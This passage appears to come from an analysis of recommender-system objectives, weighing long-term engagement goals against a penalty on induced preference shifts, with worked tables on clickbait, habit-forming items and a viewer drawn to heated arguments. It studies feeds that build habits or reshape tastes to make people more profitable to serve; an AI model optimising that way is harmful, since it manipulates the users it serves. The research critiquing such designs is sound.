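|---|---|---|
| What a company must measure | The outcome itself, in at least a few long experiments, and early signs that predict it | People's preferences, inferred from their choices, and a baseline for how these would have changed without the system |
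| Harms it catches | Those that eventually lower the outcome, such as lost trust | Changes in taste that make people more profitable to serve |
| Harms it misses | Those that raise the outcome or leave it alone, such as a habit when the outcome is retention | Those that the earlier person would also have chosen |
| Harms it can create | An incentive to build habits, or to change what people say they want | Holding people to old tastes, and a return to clickbait |
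| Cost | Months of testing, though the changes that companies launch usually raise use | Lower engagement (30% lower in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues), and no test yet on real people |

The last row probably explains why platforms have adopted long-term objectives but not the penalty. A company benefits from using a feed that improves retention, but it gives something up by adopting the penalty.

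The worked examples in the table below show how much the remedies differ in the problems they catch. Every system plans over ten sessions. The middle column subtracts 6 points for each half hour of lost sleep, a value assumed to come from a survey. The penalty gives equal weight to present, initial and natural preferences, and the example assumes that people's preferences would not have changed without the system. The last row uses the man who likes cycling videos and whose taste for heated arguments grows with each one he sees.

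| The options | Long-term engagement | Long-term engagement minus the surveyed cost | Long-term engagement with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait or solid items | Solid items (40 to 23) | Solid items (40 to 23) | Clickbait (123 to 120) |
| Habit-forming item that starts at 5, or solid items | Habit (95 to 40) | Solid items (40 to 35) | Habit (195 to 120) |
| Habit-forming item that starts at 3, or solid items | Habit (75 to 40) | Solid items (40 to 15) | Habit (135 to 120) |
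| Heated arguments or cycling videos | Arguments (3.4 to 3.0) | Arguments (3.4 to 3.0) | Cycling (9.0 to 8.4) |

The penalty brings back clickbait because the initial preferences, formed before any loss of trust, add 50 points for clickbait and 40 for solid items. The natural preferences add the same amounts, giving clickbait a total advantage of 20 points, which outweighs the loss of engagement. The penalty cannot stop the item that starts at 5 at any weight, because the person preferred it from the first day. It would stop the item that starts at 3 if the initial and natural preferences together had more than 3.5 times the weight of the present ones, instead of twice the weight.

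After ten evenings, however, the man enjoys them, so he would report no cost even in a good survey. The penalty still applies because he preferred cycling at the start. Whether the change counts as a success depends on whether he is glad of his new interest, which neither score measures.

### Using both

Because the remedies fail on different examples, a designer might combine them. Adding the penalty to a long-term objective isn't enough, as the clickbait row shows. The designer also has to decide which personal changes the penalty should cover, as Farquhar and colleagues did in their news simulation. In the examples, a designer could score every item using the person's earlier tastes and present level of trust, then subtract the surveyed harm of lost sleep. Clickbait then scores 69 against 120 for solid items, both habit-forming items fall far behind, and the cycling videos stay ahead of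 the arguments. This works because the designer knew in advance that trust should count, that tastes needed protection and that the harm was lost sleep.

A less demanding combination would train on the long-term objective and use forecasts of preference shifts only as a check before release. A poor baseline could then cause false alarms but could not distort the feed.

Long experiments can help with both remedies. Sigerson and colleagues argue that even a few are valuable, because a company can't validate a surrogate without them. If the company also offered everyone in the experiment the same list of items at the start and the end, it could compare the groups to check whether forecasts of preference shifts came true. It could also ask people whether they liked how their tastes had changed, which would begin to provide the information about meta-preferences that Ashton and Franklin want.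 Such a study would cost little more than the holdbacks that some platforms already run, although its results might give a company reason to stop a profitable practice.
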